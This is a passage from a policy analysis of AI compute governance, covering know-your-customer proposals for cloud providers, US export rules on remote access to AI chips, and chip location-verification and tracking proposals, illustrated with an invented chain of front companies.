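Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require know-your-customer checks only for customers who used a very large amount of computing. They suggested an initial threshold at the level needed to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the number of operations from the bill without looking at the customer's code. Under their proposal, a provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who crossed it without passing the checks.

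Above the threshold, the provider would record the customer's directors, registration and beneficial owners, including each owner's date of birth, nationality and home address. It would ask what the computing was for, watch for use that did not match the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, a customer's presence on the Entity List, and large data transfers to or from a country of concern.

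Egan and Heim's proposal deals with subletting briefly. Providers would investigate the details of sub-lessors "where relevant", which leaves open how a provider would discover that a tenant was subletting and how far along the chain it should look. Egan and Heim expected sponsors to use shell companies and hoped that the new US register of beneficial owners would help, but FinCEN has since exempted every company formed in the United States. Their other suggestion, government spot checks on the few customers who buy computing on this scale, does not depend on the register.

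In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed giving computing providers more duties. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers told them and, if necessary, stop a job. For any customer with enough chips to train an advanced model, the provider would check the customer's identity, obtain a declaration of the intended work and compare that declaration with the pattern of chip use. The proposal also included American customers, since American developers could produce risky models too.

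Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers can fake much of the identifying information that providers collect, such as names, billing addresses and network addresses. It is very hard, however, for customers to alter the billing record of which chips they used and for how long. For large customers, Heim and colleagues therefore point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company and its owners.

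Both proposals would probably have missed Alder because their thresholds were too high. Heim and colleagues used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from the US order of October 2023. At the 35% efficiency that DeepSeek reported for V3, Alder's 2,048 H100s would perform about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, one-eighteenth of that threshold. V3's pre-training used about one-thirtieth of it. Both runs are also well below the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Egan and Heim expected regulators to lower the threshold if training became more efficient, but a lower threshold would cover more customers and make the scheme more expensive.

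A sponsor could also stay below a threshold by training for a month with one provider and continuing from a checkpoint with the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to note how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has computed in total. Providers would then notice a customer with a cluster big enough for a reportable run, even if the customer left early.

### The orders of 2021 and 2023

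President Trump signed the first US order, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. It targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for attacks and quickly moved to others. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service", which includes rented servers, to verify their foreign customers. The rules had to cover foreign sub-lessees as well as lessees. The order also let Commerce restrict accounts linked to a country or person with a record of malicious use.

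Providers had no new duties until the Department of Commerce wrote the rules. The department asked for suggestions in September 2021, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), and received 21 comments. It did not propose any rules until more than two years later.

The order is apparently still in force. In March 2026 the president extended the underlying national emergency for another year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists the order among the steps taken under that emergency and marks only the 2023 order as revoked.

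President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 extended the plan to AI. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to report when a foreigner used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to verify their foreign customers and report such training to the US provider, which would pass the reports on. A provider would have to stop supplying any reseller that did not report. The order also required companies to report the location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take at least 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

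### The proposed rule of January 2024

BIS published its proposal under both orders on 29 January 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the proposal covered whole physical servers, and therefore bare-metal rental. It also notes that BIS counted about 25 core providers, with an upper bound of almost 2,000 firms.

Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers, adapted to its size and risks. The provider would have had to verify the identity of each customer and its beneficial owners. Greenberg Traurig quotes the definition of a beneficial owner as an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or "exercises substantial control" over it. The control test matters for front companies because it would cover whoever directed Birch through a loan or a nominee. According to Cleary Gottlieb,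 providers would also have had to certify their programmes every year and keep records for two years.

Suppose that the rule had taken effect, that Dogwood was an American company and that everybody further up the chain was foreign:

| Company | Duty under the proposed rule | What the check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | Probably none, because it rents out space and power, not computers | Nothing new |
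| Dogwood | Verify Cedar and its owners, and make sure Cedar verifies its own foreign customers | Who controls Cedar |
| Cedar | Verify Birch and its owners, and report large training runs to Dogwood | Alder's role, if Birch tells the truth or Cedar catches the lie |
| Birch | Probably none, because its account is with Cedar | Nothing new |

The rule would have extended customer checks one step past Dogwood's direct customer, but probably no further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person who has an account with a US provider and supplies the service to a third party. Cedar fits this description. If Cedar sold to a second reseller, that company's account would be with Cedar, so the duty to check customers would apparently not reach the second reseller's own customers.

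If Dogwood were Malaysian and had no US provider above it, no company in the chain would have had a know-your-customer duty. The 2021 order defines a US provider by the company's nationality, not the origin of its chips. It includes an American company's foreign branches but does not mention separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, which commenters had urged Commerce to exclude. Megaspeed and Datasection are foreign companies, as is Indosat, which rented Blackwell chips to INF Tech. The rule might have reached American companies such as Google and Microsoft, which reportedly offered Chinese customers servers outside China.

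According to JD Supra, the programme did not cover accounts held by US persons unless the accounts were resold to a foreigner or acquired a foreign owner. A front company could therefore try to avoid the programme by claiming to be American. BIS wanted providers to use reasonable care to check such claims, and Steptoe warned that in practice providers might have to apply most of the procedure to every customer.

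The duty to report a training run also depended on the provider having "knowledge" of it, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains. A bare-metal host does not see the tenant's program, so it would often have to rely on the tenant's word. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition asked BIS to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would be efficient when customers were honest, and it would protect providers from liability for lies they could not detect. But a sponsor willing to set up Birch would also have Birch sign a false certification.

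Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in a copy collected in March 2025. No final version is known. Trump revoked the 2023 order that had called for the sections on training reports and resellers. BIS could in principle still finish the section on identifying foreign customers under the 2021 order.

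### Warning signs for chip sellers

In January 2025, BIS introduced a KYC form, which Miller & Chevalier describe as one element of a due-diligence rule for the factories that make and package advanced chips. The form helps a factory check who has ordered a chip design, not who later rents the finished chip.

When BIS dropped the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, it issued guidance with warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips. The signs include a buyer that first ordered such chips after the October 2022 export controls, has little or no online presence, gives an unsuitable address or will not say who the end user is. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers.

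A seller that ignored such signs risked prosecution, because export law treats deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. The guidance was useful against a company such as Hao Global, which ordered $10.8 million of equipment from a vacant office suite. It was much less useful against the rental chain, because the company that sold servers to Dogwood would have found an established cloud business with a real data hall, and Birch might not yet have existed. BIS did not require Dogwood or Cedar to identify every tenant, and its warning about training for Chinese developers did not cover ordinary commercial models.

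### Rules outside the United States

The European Union, Britain, Singapore and Malaysia all require banks to identify customers and their owners, but none appears to have imposed a similar general duty on companies that rent out AI chips.

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the developer. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations and intends to offer it in the EU must notify the European Commission. A hidden sponsor could choose not to notify, and the Act does not require the host to report the run. Heim and colleagues mention a separate EU rule that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic. Those statistics would show that Elm's hall was busy, but they do not include the tenants' names.

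British money-laundering rules cover letting agents who arrange expensive leases, so an agent who finds a tenant for an office building may have to verify that tenant. A cloud company that rents out $8.8 million of chip time does not have to verify its customer. In Singapore, the firm that registers Birch or supplies its nominee director must check who owns it, but the neocloud that later takes Birch as a customer has no equivalent duty. Malaysia has required cloud companies to register for a licence since 2022, so the government knows who the hosts are. Malaysia's permit for re-exporting US chips does not apply to a tenant who uses chips that stay in the country.

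Sanctions give hosts a narrower reason to check names. European and British companies must not supply people or organisations on their governments' asset-freeze lists, or companies that those parties own. If Alder is not on these lists, its name would not trigger an alert even if Birch disclosed it.

India went further than any of these. In April 2022 its cyber-security agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres as well as cloud companies to keep customers' validated names and addresses, their "ownership pattern" and their purpose for hiring the service for at least five years. These records are close to those that Egan and Heim proposed, but the order has no computing threshold. However, a record of Birch's owners is only as reliable as the host's checks, and keeping a customer's details is a lighter duty than investigating whom the customer serves.

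### Cost, privacy and false papers

Companies that commented on the 2021 order expected compliance to be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022, which gives this concern some support. They argue, however, that a computing scheme would affect only a few providers and customers, who could easily afford it. This is a good argument for their own proposal but a weaker one for the 2024 rule, which covered foreign customers of every size.

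Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to providers headquartered elsewhere. There is some precedent in India, where ExpressVPN, which sells private internet connections, removed its servers in 2022 rather than comply with the CERT-In order. But its customers were paying for anonymity, and a developer that needs thousands of chips in one place has fewer alternatives. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt common rules, but acknowledge that this could hurt the American chip industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also includes KYC in a plan for global limits on training, which would need even broader agreement.

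Privacy is harder to settle, because reports about foreign customers would give their data to a government they may not trust. Heim and colleagues note that the US government obtained access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022 under its foreign-intelligence powers, and that Europe's highest court struck down two EU–US agreements on data transfers. They propose that a provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, if that country is an ally. A provider could also keep most records private and report only reasonable suspicions. Neither arrangement would require access to the customer's model or training data.

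Some commenters thought capable attackers would get around identity checks. A hacker who rents one server for a day probably can, using a stolen card. A sponsor that needs 2,048 chips for three months has a harder time because, as Egan and Heim point out, purchases of this size usually involve negotiations with a sales team. Someone at Cedar could ask for Birch's accounts, speak to its engineers and find out where the $8.8 million is coming from. The developer that flew hard drives to Malaysia met less scrutiny once it rented through a company with local directors. Questions about the money and the engineers would have been harder for it to answer than questions about those directors.

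## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, chip suppliers and many hosts outside the United States have had a legal reason to ask a company like Birch whom it is acting for. On that day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force an interim final rule on remote access, which means the rule took effect before the public had commented on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the text. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's official term for AI.

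BIS's headquarters test already barred Alder from buying advanced chips without a licence, whatever the country of purchase. The new rule covers chips that another company buys and Alder uses over a network. It applies whatever the cloud company's nationality, so it covers Dogwood's chips even if Dogwood is Malaysian. The unfinished US customer-identification rule of 2024 would not have covered a Malaysian cloud company.

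### Section 744.24, element by element

The rule adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that covered items are going to a data centre that gives certain companies, most of them Chinese, access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS can also impose the requirement on a particular supplier by notifying it of a risk (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

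The rule covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Export law often exempts foreign-made goods with a small share of American content, but a seller that knows of a prohibited use can't rely on that exemption under this rule. A Taiwanese server with Nvidia chips is therefore still covered.

The rule applies to data centres in Norway or Japan as well as Malaysia, but not to those in the United States. National Law Review points out that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, and that the rule's other trigger, a transfer within a country, applies only to foreign countries. Alder could therefore rent chips in Texas without coming under section 744.24. This may help explain why Chinese companies were reportedly looking for American capacity through local entities soon after the rule appeared.

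The supplier adds up the TPP of all the chips that the restricted customer can use, at one site or across "linked data centers", meaning sites that a physical or digital network connects so that they share work and data as a single system. A host therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two halls. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is less clear whether a host must combine the totals of separate customers. Three unrelated Chinese start-ups with 300 H100s each would be well below the threshold individually but above it together.

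The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Access counts if it is "to or for" such a company. BIS writes in the preamble that this includes computing for an outside customer that trains, helps to train or provides models for a restricted company. A host would therefore come under the rule if an independent laboratory in Singapore used it to train a model for Alder on enough chips.

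"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. To show that it lacked knowledge, it has to obtain the data centre's customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must cover any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country, with no minimum percentage. In the ownership example with Hazel, a bank applying a 25% test would have missed Alder's stake in Birch. Dogwood's checks should find that stake and any loan that gave Alder control without shares.

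A small Chinese shareholding does not by itself trigger the licence requirement, which still depends on headquarters. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the note on customer checks as extending "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If that is correct, a sponsor could not escape the requirement by selling its shares in a front company and continuing to direct it.

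If the data centre can't or won't supply the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers shipping without a licence must tell recipients in writing that a later change of use may need BIS's permission.

BIS treats such a change as a transfer, even if no chip moves. Suppose a host bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 for a Malaysian bank and rents them to Alder in 2027. The host would then need a licence, and so would any later owner of the chips who had no part in the original purchase.

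Hosts that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. The provision does not define "significant volume", though the 12 million threshold is the obvious candidate. A host that carries on without a licence may "face future export restrictions", so although BIS can't switch off chips that are already in Johor, for example, it can make it hard for their owner to get more.

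The rule exempts computing that a customer uses exclusively for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the TPP and the checks it made. Katten warns, however, that the preamble differs from this exemption, allowing hosts of recommender systems to continue for 90 days but then requiring a licence. The discrepancy matters to companies such as ByteDance, whose TikTok feed depends on recommendations. A sponsor could also falsely claim to be training a recommender system, and a bare-metal host would have trouble checking the claim, because developers train recommender systems on the same chips as language models.

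### Licences for five countries

The other main change is that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the tenants will be. BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Holland & Knight lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies that BIS has approved in advance.

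Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement, but the supplier must report each transaction by the first business day of the following month. The report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and give the product, quantity and TPP. National Law Review does not list serial numbers among the required contents. The exemption gives a front company a reason to present itself as American, but the false claim would appear in a report to the US government.

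These licences would have affected many of the smuggling schemes. For example, Earthmade's alleged customers in Malaysia and Singapore would have had to appear in a licence application, and an official could then have asked whether those customers had a building for the servers. A smuggler can still invent a customer in a country that doesn't require a licence.

### Who must question whom in the invented chain

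Suppose Dogwood is a Malaysian company that wants more servers for Elm's hall. The server maker has to apply for a licence because the hall is in Malaysia, and also has to obtain Dogwood's customer checks.

| Company | Whom it questions | Reason for asking | Result of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Dogwood | It must be able to show that it lacks "knowledge" | It ships in good faith |
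| Dogwood | Cedar | It has the chips, so it needs a licence if their use changes | It serves Alder unknowingly |
| Cedar | Birch | Dogwood's contract requires it, if Dogwood has added such a clause | It passes the false answer on to Dogwood |
| Elm | Probably nobody | It supplies only space and power | Nothing changes |

The rule places its duties mainly on companies that supply or hold chips. Cedar has no chips, so Dogwood has to use its contract to make Cedar question its customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says existing contracts may not provide for this. Katten recommends that contracts ban resale to restricted companies, require a written statement of the intended use, and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

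The inquiry stops at Birch, the only company in the chain that knows about Alder. If Birch refuses to name its owners, neither Cedar nor Dogwood can complete its file, and the server maker faces the presumption of knowledge. If Birch instead supplies a nominee's name, a plausible business plan and a signed denial, all three files look complete. Under the rule, a hidden sponsor therefore does better if Birch lies convincingly than if it refuses to answer.

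The honest companies may discover such a lie. If Alder's engineers ask Dogwood's support desk for help, or Cedar finds that Alder's money pays Birch's invoices, the honest companies become aware of a high probability that Birch lied and can no longer rely on its signature. The audit right is probably the most useful of Katten's clauses, because it would let Cedar see Birch's bank records before an investigator asks for them.

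### What 12 million TPP means for a training run

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay just below the threshold and 758 exceed it. (A rating of 15,824 is also in use and raises both numbers by one.) National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or five 72-chip GB200 racks also exceed the threshold. 758 H100s would draw about 1.1 megawatts at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip calculated for Meta's site. BIS's guidance of May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new threshold covers much smaller installations.

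DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3. On 757 chips the same work takes:

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours, or about 153 days

Training V3 took about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. A sponsor willing to wait five months could train a similar model on a smaller cluster in a foreign data centre without the host needing a licence under section 744.24. This assumes that the smaller cluster works as efficiently, which is reasonable because fewer chips have to wait for one another.

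The threshold limits a restricted customer's computing speed but not its total computation. At V3's efficiency, 757 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, or two and a half times V3's pre-training. They would need well over two years to reach the usual estimate for GPT-4. A developer competing to release the best model can't wait that long, and it needs chips for experiments during the main run. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to the largest runs, but a patient developer can still train a model of V3's class below the threshold. Improvements in training methods will increase what 757 chips can do.

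The reported rentals were much larger:

| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 run in China, for comparison | 512 H800s | 8 million | 0.7 |
| Alder's invented run | 2,048 H100s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | About 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance's Spring in Norway | 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Datasection near Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 |
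| Aolani's plan for ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The figure for INF Tech assumes GB200-class chips. All the rentals in the table would need a licence if they continued on this scale. However, the measure does not depend on what the chips are doing, and BIS intends to cover running advanced models as well as training them. A host that rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company would face the same licence requirement whether the company used them to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

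For experiments or smaller models, a sponsor could also stay below the threshold by taking 700 chips from each of three hosts whose data centres are not linked.

### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS used the same document to remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes how that rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier treatment for 18 favoured countries and quotas for many others. A customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is more than twice the new threshold, but the new threshold limits the computing power that restricted customers can use rather than shipments.

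The repeal also removes the export control on model weights. That control covered only unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have stopped Alder from taking its finished model home. The new rule focuses on the chips and does not control the export of finished models.

### Whether renting was already illegal

Lawyers disagree about whether rentals that began before November 2026 needed a licence. BIS maintains that many did, under an October 2023 rule that covers chips sent to any country "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

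BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. Its current argument concerns the earlier shipment of the chips, before anyone rented them, so it does not directly contradict that advice. If a supplier sent servers to Malaysia knowing that they were meant for a Chinese tenant, BIS can argue that the supplier exported them "for" the tenant.

The argument then depends on what "for" covers. In a passage that Holland & Knight quote, BIS states that the control "has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips or are their declared end users. BIS says it also covers a Chinese company that bought the chips directly or indirectly, or that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, using more than 50% of the data centre's computing capacity. On that reading, the new section mainly adds cases in which the restricted company uses half of the capacity or less.

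The 50% test is awkward to apply because the same rental could be lawful or illegal depending on the size of the data centre. A tenant with 2,300 chips might use nearly all of a small data centre or a tenth of a large one. The supplier's knowledge at the time of the sale matters too. Indosat bought its servers after Aivres had helped it secure INF Tech as a client, so BIS could ask whether Aivres had exported them "for" INF. BIS would have a weaker case against a supplier whose customer found a Chinese tenant a year after the sale.

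Several law firms doubt that companies could have known of this reading. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) takes a similar view. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says restricted companies had been able to rent chips remotely under the earlier controls.

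BIS's own conduct supports the doubters. Its May 2025 warning about Chinese model training covered only possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, which would be odd if most such rentals already needed a licence. American courts may defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule, but they are reluctant to when that reading surprises companies. A criminal conviction would also require a wilful violation, which is hard to prove against a company that followed the usual legal advice.

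BIS seems to have a better case where the Chinese company effectively bought the chips. The phrase "for an entity" fits a customer that chose the machines and paid their full price in advance more naturally than one that rented existing capacity by the month. Apex's deposits to Megaspeed could therefore matter more to this argument than its service agreements.

BIS advises companies that violated the 2023 rule, as the agency now interprets it, to report themselves. A host that does so may reduce its penalty but could also be conceding that the deal was illegal. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting.

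### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access itself. The House had passed the bill, but the Senate had not acted on it when the new rule took effect. BIS instead based the rule on its existing powers over goods. The rule regulates the shipment of chips and treats a new remote user as a change in the chips' use.

A host could challenge the second step by arguing that its chips stay in the same racks, under the same operator, and only the person logging in changes. BIS can plausibly answer that the chips need not move, because export law has long counted a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. But a challenger would point out that BIS itself supported the bill.

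Passing the bill would give future controls a firmer legal basis. It would not show that the 2023 rule covered renting, and companies accused over earlier deals could cite the bill as evidence that Congress saw a gap.

### Objections and replies

Companies' most immediate objection is that they can't yet tell what compliance requires. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the new section is likely to be "onerous", partly because hosts must measure computing across all their customers without knowing how to add it up. Hosts also depend on BIS to decide their applications before the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. In its defence, BIS did warn the industry in May 2025 about training for Chinese developers, and it can clarify the text after the comment period. Neither helps a host whose application is still pending at the deadline.

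Nvidia's broader objection, that export controls give business to foreign competitors, also applies to this rule. Supporters can answer that Chinese developers preferred to rent Nvidia's chips even when Huawei's were available, so losing access leaves them worse off.

For governments in Southeast Asia, the rule means that the US government decides which chips their data centres can receive, even when no Chinese customer is involved. Local neoclouds also have a grievance, because an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without the five-country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. BIS answers that the five countries are diversion risks, and prosecutors' allegations about servers that went through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand give that claim some support. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter licensing.

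BIS will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with US enforcement when it reviews applications, so a government can improve its companies' chances by supervising data centres more closely. Malaysia had begun to do so by mid-November, when its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would help Malaysia notice missing chips, but they would not include the names of the tenants using the chips.

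## Chip location checks and ownership registries

Malaysia's new disclosures, like most export filings, depend on chip owners telling the truth about where their chips are. Location checks and ownership registries could test those declarations. A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server in a known place. A registry lists each chip's owner and site, so an inspector knows which chips should respond. Researchers and lawmakers have promoted both mainly as defences against smuggling.

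### How a reply time limits distance

Satellite navigation looks like the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. They are also easy to fake, for about $200 in one demonstration. Brass and Aarne, who cite that figure in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report, recommend measuring delays instead. A basic check has four steps:

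1. A trusted server, called a landmark, notes the time and sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that it cannot export.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and verifies the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

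The last step uses this bound:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds (ms), and all of that time is counted as travel, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. If signing the reply takes at least 1 ms, subtracting that time reduces the limit to 400 km. The server should subtract only time that the chip cannot avoid using, or the limit will be too small.

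A smuggler with a private radio or satellite link might beat the speed of light in fibre, but not the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. The fastest possible replies to Singapore are:

| Place of the chip | Approximate distance | Through fibre | At the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
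| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 9 ms | 6 ms |
| Southern tip of Hainan, China | 1,970 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

A reply in under 13 ms therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, whatever link the owner uses. It doesn't show whether the chip is in Johor or Jakarta, but an export official may only need to know that it isn't in China. IAPS treats checking this as a separate and much easier problem than locating a chip that could be anywhere. With many well-placed landmarks, the best methods for locating such a chip have a median error below 10 km, though other methods can be wrong by up to 1,000 km.

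### Keys, servers and detours

The bound on a chip's distance holds only if that chip sent the reply. An owner who extracted the chip's private key could put it on a small computer in Singapore, which would reply promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to do this. They propose identifying chips by a fingerprint of the hardware instead of a key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

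The check also depends on the landmarks being where they are supposed to be and reporting accurate times. If someone secretly moved the Singapore server to Hong Kong, or changed its clock readings, a chip in Shenzhen would appear to be in Southeast Asia. Measuring the delays between landmarks would probably expose a server that had moved.

Chips that are where their owners say they are will often fail the check because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. If a poor connection means a chip in Johor takes 30 ms to answer a server in Singapore, the check shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server. Brass and Aarne experimented with real delays and a stricter limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, and concluded that nearby chips might answer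 too slowly in more than half of cases. A slow reply is therefore very weak evidence of smuggling, but it is a reason to repeat the check from a closer server.

A verifier can reduce these failures by assuming that signals travel at the usual speed of internet traffic, which is slower than the physical limit. That gives up the physical guarantee, because an owner with a private fibre line could answer faster than the verifier expects from that distance. Ordinary network pings are weaker still, since their timing isn't protected from tampering. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes attacks that add and remove delay and can make a computer appear to be within a few tens of kilometres of any location the attacker chooses. An unpredictable challenge and a signature prevent the chip's owner from preparing a reply early. The owner can still delay the reply, but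 under the simple bound this only makes the circle larger.

Published results from real AI clusters are scarce. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says without giving error rates that working prototypes exist on H100s. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. That suggests tracking is practical when the chips' owner wants it to work, but tracking a smuggler's chips would be harder.

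### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that data-centre operators install themselves to monitor their chips. An open-source program on each server would send readings such as power use and errors to a portal that Nvidia hosts, but could not change the chip's settings. The announcement did not mention smuggling, but Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers (TRT World, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*).

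The version that Nvidia released in May 2026 also checks each chip's identity by attestation, daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The software can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but cannot verify their identity in this way, so it could not authenticate Alder's 2,048 H100s.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to answer questions in the House of Representatives, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets them show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. Nvidia also promised to check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 136,000 units of hardware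 that Megaspeed alone had imported.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no deadline and did not explain how the audits would verify location. A more basic limit is that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A smuggler has no reason to enrol a stolen server, and an auditor won't notice it is missing without an independent list of what the customer bought.

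### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that chipmakers couldn't meet a mandatory tracking requirement without entirely new technology, and that owners could easily fake the results, according to a Semafor report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

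Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" when they discussed the technical details of chip tracking with him. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

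Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would not settle the matter. But Nvidia has since required many customers to use its own location software, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chipmakers can't build such a tool. The claim that owners can fake the results is more defensible. Whether they can depends on how well the chip protects its key, and neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's announcement includes test results on this.

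### The Chip Security Act

Foster and seven other House members introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The requirement seems to leave out chips already abroad, unless they change hands again.

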